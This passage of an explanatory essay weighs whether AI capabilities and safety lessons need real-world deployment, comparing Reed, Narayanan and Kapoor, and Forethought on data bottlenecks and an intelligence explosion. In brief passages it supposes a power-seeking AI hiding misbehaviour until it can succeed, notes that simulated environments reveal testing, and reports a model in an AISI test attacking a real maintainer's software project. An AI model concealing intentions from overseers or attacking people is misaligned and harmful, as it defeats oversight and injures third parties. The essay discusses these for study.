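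The missing feedback matters less if small failures resemble large ones. If a system that would seize power also tends to lie, cheat or break rules in minor ways first, researchers can learn from those incidents and correct the cause in time. But they will learn little about it from minor incidents if it behaves well until it has a real chance of success. Nobody has good evidence on this for systems much more capable than today's, and people who disagree about it will interpret the same test results very differently.

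Most safety research can get fast and trustworthy feedback before release. Developers can produce thousands of hallucinations and successful jailbreaks in a lab and learn from each one. Such feedback isn't available for a small group of failures, but many people went into the field because of them.

Even near misses can cause harm. AISI learned a lot from the July incident because its test used the real internet, but that also exposed a real maintainer to attack. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. This makes its tests safer, but a simulated internet gives a model another possible sign that it is being tested.

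## Could AI research automated inside a lab keep improving without deployment?

If AI systems come to do all of an AI company's research, each model could help build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some forecasters expect this to produce AI that surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work within about a year, even if the models are barely used outside the company. Capabilities research would then need almost no feedback from users, but some lessons about safety would still come only from public use.

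The forecast combines two claims: that AI could keep getting better at AI research inside a lab, and that it would also get better at everything else, such as designing drugs or running a company. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. He thinks an isolated lab would improve its models against benchmarks, and that these would seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the benchmarks.

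Reed's premise is that models become good at what they practise. A language model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still be far from able to work as a lawyer, and it can lose at tic-tac-toe. Developers now build practice environments for reinforcement learning one at a time. An engineer at Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, spends about a week on one that fixes a single failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills don't transfer easily between tasks, and says AI companies have yet to show otherwise.

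He then argues that the data for most kinds of practice doesn't exist. The internet holds plenty of writing about work but few records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion, but Reed says it isn't great at playing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency, the ability to learn a task from less data, wouldn't help if there are no records to learn from.

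Reed also doesn't think a lab could simulate the missing practice, because it couldn't tell whether a model was improving at the real task, much as automated tests passed code that the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected. Some of the information a simulation would need also doesn't exist yet. Reed borrows an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people reveal what they want through what they buy and do. Until customers can choose a product, nobody knows how much they want it, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't include their choices.

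Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within the first five minutes.

This last premise is also true of human founders, who don't know what customers will want and learn by opening for business. It is therefore a better argument against AI that leaves the lab already expert at everything than against AI that learns quickly after deployment. Reed replies that a lab couldn't develop such a fast learner either, because it would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method was best.

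Reed allows some exceptions. An AI company can be its own customer for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. It could also recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. Because he would welcome a slower path to superintelligence, he tells readers to discount his argument.

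### Self-driving cars and the adoption loop

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish AI methods, which can improve quickly in a lab, from applications, which developers have to make reliable in the field. Narayanan summarizes their conclusion in slides based on the essay as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." In their account, people adopt a product, their use exposes faults and produces data, developers improve the product, and more people adopt it.

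Their main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades. A car company can expand its road tests only as fast as safety allows, a limit that doesn't apply to a chess program playing itself.

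Road tests also reveal faults that few people would think to simulate. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. A more serious failure occurred in medicine, where the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

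More recent work shows how much practice simulation can supply. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a system that learned to drive entirely in simulation, covering 1.6 billion kilometres. The simulator produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight GPUs. If the simulated cars averaged 30 kilometres an hour, that machine would cover the distance in about six days. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a real-world total about a fifth as large, which took years to reach.

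The simulated driver beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks and did well on recorded real-world scenarios. This is evidence against Reed's claim that simulation can't supply practice, at least for a task with well-understood physics and rules. But testing on recorded scenarios is offline evaluation, and a good score doesn't establish that a car is safe on public roads. For driving, simulation can apparently replace more of the practice than of the final safety testing.

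Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar feedback loops in less dangerous work. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share, so developers may have to learn separately in each industry or even each company. New scientific knowledge can require experiments on people, and societies won't let AI companies run as many of these as they like.

### Why AI research may be different

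The research organisation Forethought answers arguments like Reed's in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It points out that an AI lab is already a real deployment setting for AI research. If a model is bad at planning experiments, the lab can watch it fail on real projects, write tests for that weakness and create practice tasks. The lab's human experts can help until the models surpass them.

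This removes much of the need for customers, but it doesn't make research easy to check. Lambert argues in *State of play of AI progress* that a lower loss or a higher evaluation score is a narrow signal, and that researchers rely more on examining data and following their intuitions. While developing the Tülu 3 models, his team found, through what he calls luck, that a small synthetic dataset for instruction following also improved mathematics and reasoning.

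Tests of automated research may therefore exaggerate how close it is. METR warns that agents might solve textbook problems in AI research benchmarks without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading labs use. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

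But a lab employs many experts who can judge such papers, so it doesn't need users to overcome this obstacle.

Reed thinks AI research also lacks data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article about the dispute, reports his view that AI research involves many skills people learn only through experience, from coordinating dozens of projects to manufacturing chips. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the recording would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use such data. Forethought partly agrees, accepting that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research judgement.

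### Forethought's plan for learning other jobs

Forethought expects the main acceleration to begin once AI systems without human help would make about as much research progress as a company's human researchers without AI. From then on, AI could rapidly improve the software used to build AI, even with much the same chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion and expects AI to learn most other jobs afterwards.

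AI companies wouldn't need millions of examples of each job, because AI researchers would first have invented a much more efficient way to learn. Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master both games. Today's language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers developed for text but that also works for images and sound. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

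A lab could look for such a method on purpose. Its AI researchers might develop one on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly a model using it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government IT system. They would keep the methods that transferred best and also try them on a few real-world tasks.

The chosen method would still need real data about each job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI "300 years' worth of experience". That figure is right if it means working years, since 1,000 × 4/12 is about 333. To learn skills specific to a single role, AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would, which would take longer.

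These 333 years would all come from the same four months. Recordings made from March to June wouldn't show an accountant preparing the annual accounts in January, or whether a factory manager's decision in May still looked wise two years later. Companies could add older records of decisions whose results they know, but many never recorded how they made those decisions.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose an economy has 800 distinct jobs, and an AI company pays $50 for each recorded hour. Recording 800,000 people, an average of 1,000 per job, for four months of full-time work (about 693 hours each) would cost roughly $28 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing.

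### The delays that Forethought concedes

Forethought expects two data problems to slow the software intelligence explosion. One is what it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and a single paper won't be enough to teach it to models that learn inefficiently. AI would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, which takes time and computing power.

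The other problem is that the quality of human work is limited. Companies have improved their training data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking for longer about each one. Expertise is already scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI companies, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire to find ways to attack a model.

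Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also argues that progress would still accelerate, because the problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. The table illustrates this with invented figures for how many months each of four successive improvements of equal size would take.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
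|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data problems | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| Steps take 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as long | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

In the second row, each step is still half as long as the one before. In the third row, the data problems get worse at each step, and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, which nobody can check until AI has surpassed human researchers.

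A shortage of computing power could matter more. Models of the explosion use a number r, which measures the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2ʳ. Progress can accelerate without more chips if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1. Forethought says that if past progress would have been half as fast without bigger training runs, r would be half as large, so an estimate of 1.6 would become 0.8. Forethought grants that this could well block the explosion, but counts it as a limit on computing rather than data.

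### How much past progress came from better data

These estimates of r come from past progress, so the cause of that progress matters. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability. His best guess is that this requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

If software had become ten times as efficient each year, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in model design account for this gain, and thinks much of it came from better data. Developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and trained small models on the output of larger ones. The small model DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the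 training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model.

Beren Millidge reached a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He sees few recent algorithmic changes with a massive effect, and notes that the main one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also depends on its datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from different years. Better data accounted for more of the improvement than better designs, though the article warns against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered.

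*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports another explanation. Most of the innovations it covers each improved efficiency by less than 1.5 times. MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with a transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. To explain progress in large models, the researchers extrapolated to 10²³ operations, about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. They also measured loss, and better data may improve performance on particular tasks more than it improves loss.

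Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. Neither implies that progress came from deployment, since developers can filter web pages, hire experts and generate synthetic examples before any user sees the model. The evidence therefore supports Reed's doubts about algorithms more than his claim that companies need real-world use. It also weakens forecasts that treat past progress as a series of clever ideas that AI could produce faster. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely, but he doesn't rule it out, partly because a lab might keep improving its models by building better practice environments.

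### Sample efficiency, transfer and company data

Reed and Forethought agree that AI will need some data from real jobs. They disagree about how much it will need and how soon companies can get it, both of which depend heavily on sample efficiency. Suppose 1,000 recorded workers each handle two insurance claims a day. Collecting a million examples would take 500 working days, or about two years, while collecting a thousand would take half a day. But if fraud usually takes a year to come to light, a system trained on either number of examples would still need at least a year to learn which decisions were right.

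Humans show that efficient learning is possible. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. The comparison overstates the teenager's efficiency, because the teenager has already spent some 100,000 waking hours learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning. It is more hopeful about models that learn on the job from their context, the material they can draw on while working. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this kind of learning is already efficient, but only for a limited set of tasks, and they doubt that a single breakthrough would work everywhere.

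The evidence on transfer also supports Forethought less than it first appears to. The transformer worked on images as well as text, but researchers still had to collect the images. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success at both is little evidence that a similar method could learn to manage a hospital. The digital tasks in Forethought's plan are more varied, but a lab would favour ones it can score quickly. A learning method that has always had quick, clear feedback might do badly at jobs without it. To address this, Forethought sensibly proposes including some real-world tasks in the tests, but the lab would then have to wait for their results.

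Many companies may refuse to share their data. AI firms currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data, because a company that shares what it knows may help its competitors. Forethought thinks an AI company could pay a business more for its data, perhaps in shares, than the business expects to earn. It could also train a separate model that only that business may use. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepts, its rivals will find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

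That year leaves little time for contracts, objections from employees and failed first attempts. Reed, crediting the researcher Herbie Bradley, adds that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make earlier recordings out of date. Reed thinks AI companies may prefer to enter one industry after another and run the businesses themselves. They would then own the data but would have to wait for real customers, like any other business.

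Forethought's case is stronger for AI research, where a lab can observe real work and experts are close at hand, while Reed's is stronger for jobs whose results depend on customers or institutions, or take a long time to appear. Many jobs fall between these, and the evidence doesn't yet show how quickly AI could learn them. Transformer describes the dispute as one about timing, with one side expecting the world to start changing within months of automated AI research and the other expecting it to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

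### What each view implies for safety lessons

If Reed is right, broad capability gains also have to wait for deployment. A company couldn't build a superhuman hospital manager until hospitals had used weaker versions, and using them would reveal some of their safety failures. Outside coding and AI research, capability and safety researchers would depend on the same users and often wait about equally long for results.

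Reed concludes that AI policy may be paying too much attention to models that companies use internally. But a model doesn't have to be good at every job to be dangerous. During AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project using coding and hacking skills, which a lab can develop without customers.

If Forethought is right, AI could become far more capable before the public has used any of the models in between. Lab research on safety might speed up as well, as it did when Chen and colleagues' agents worked on known alignment failures, but studies of how AI affects people over time would not. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a three-week trial of a chatbot's effects would span 30 weeks of progress at the old rate, enough for three of OpenAI's 2025 updates. A harm that took six months to appear would surface after five years' worth of progress at that rate, and the model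 that caused it might be long out of use.
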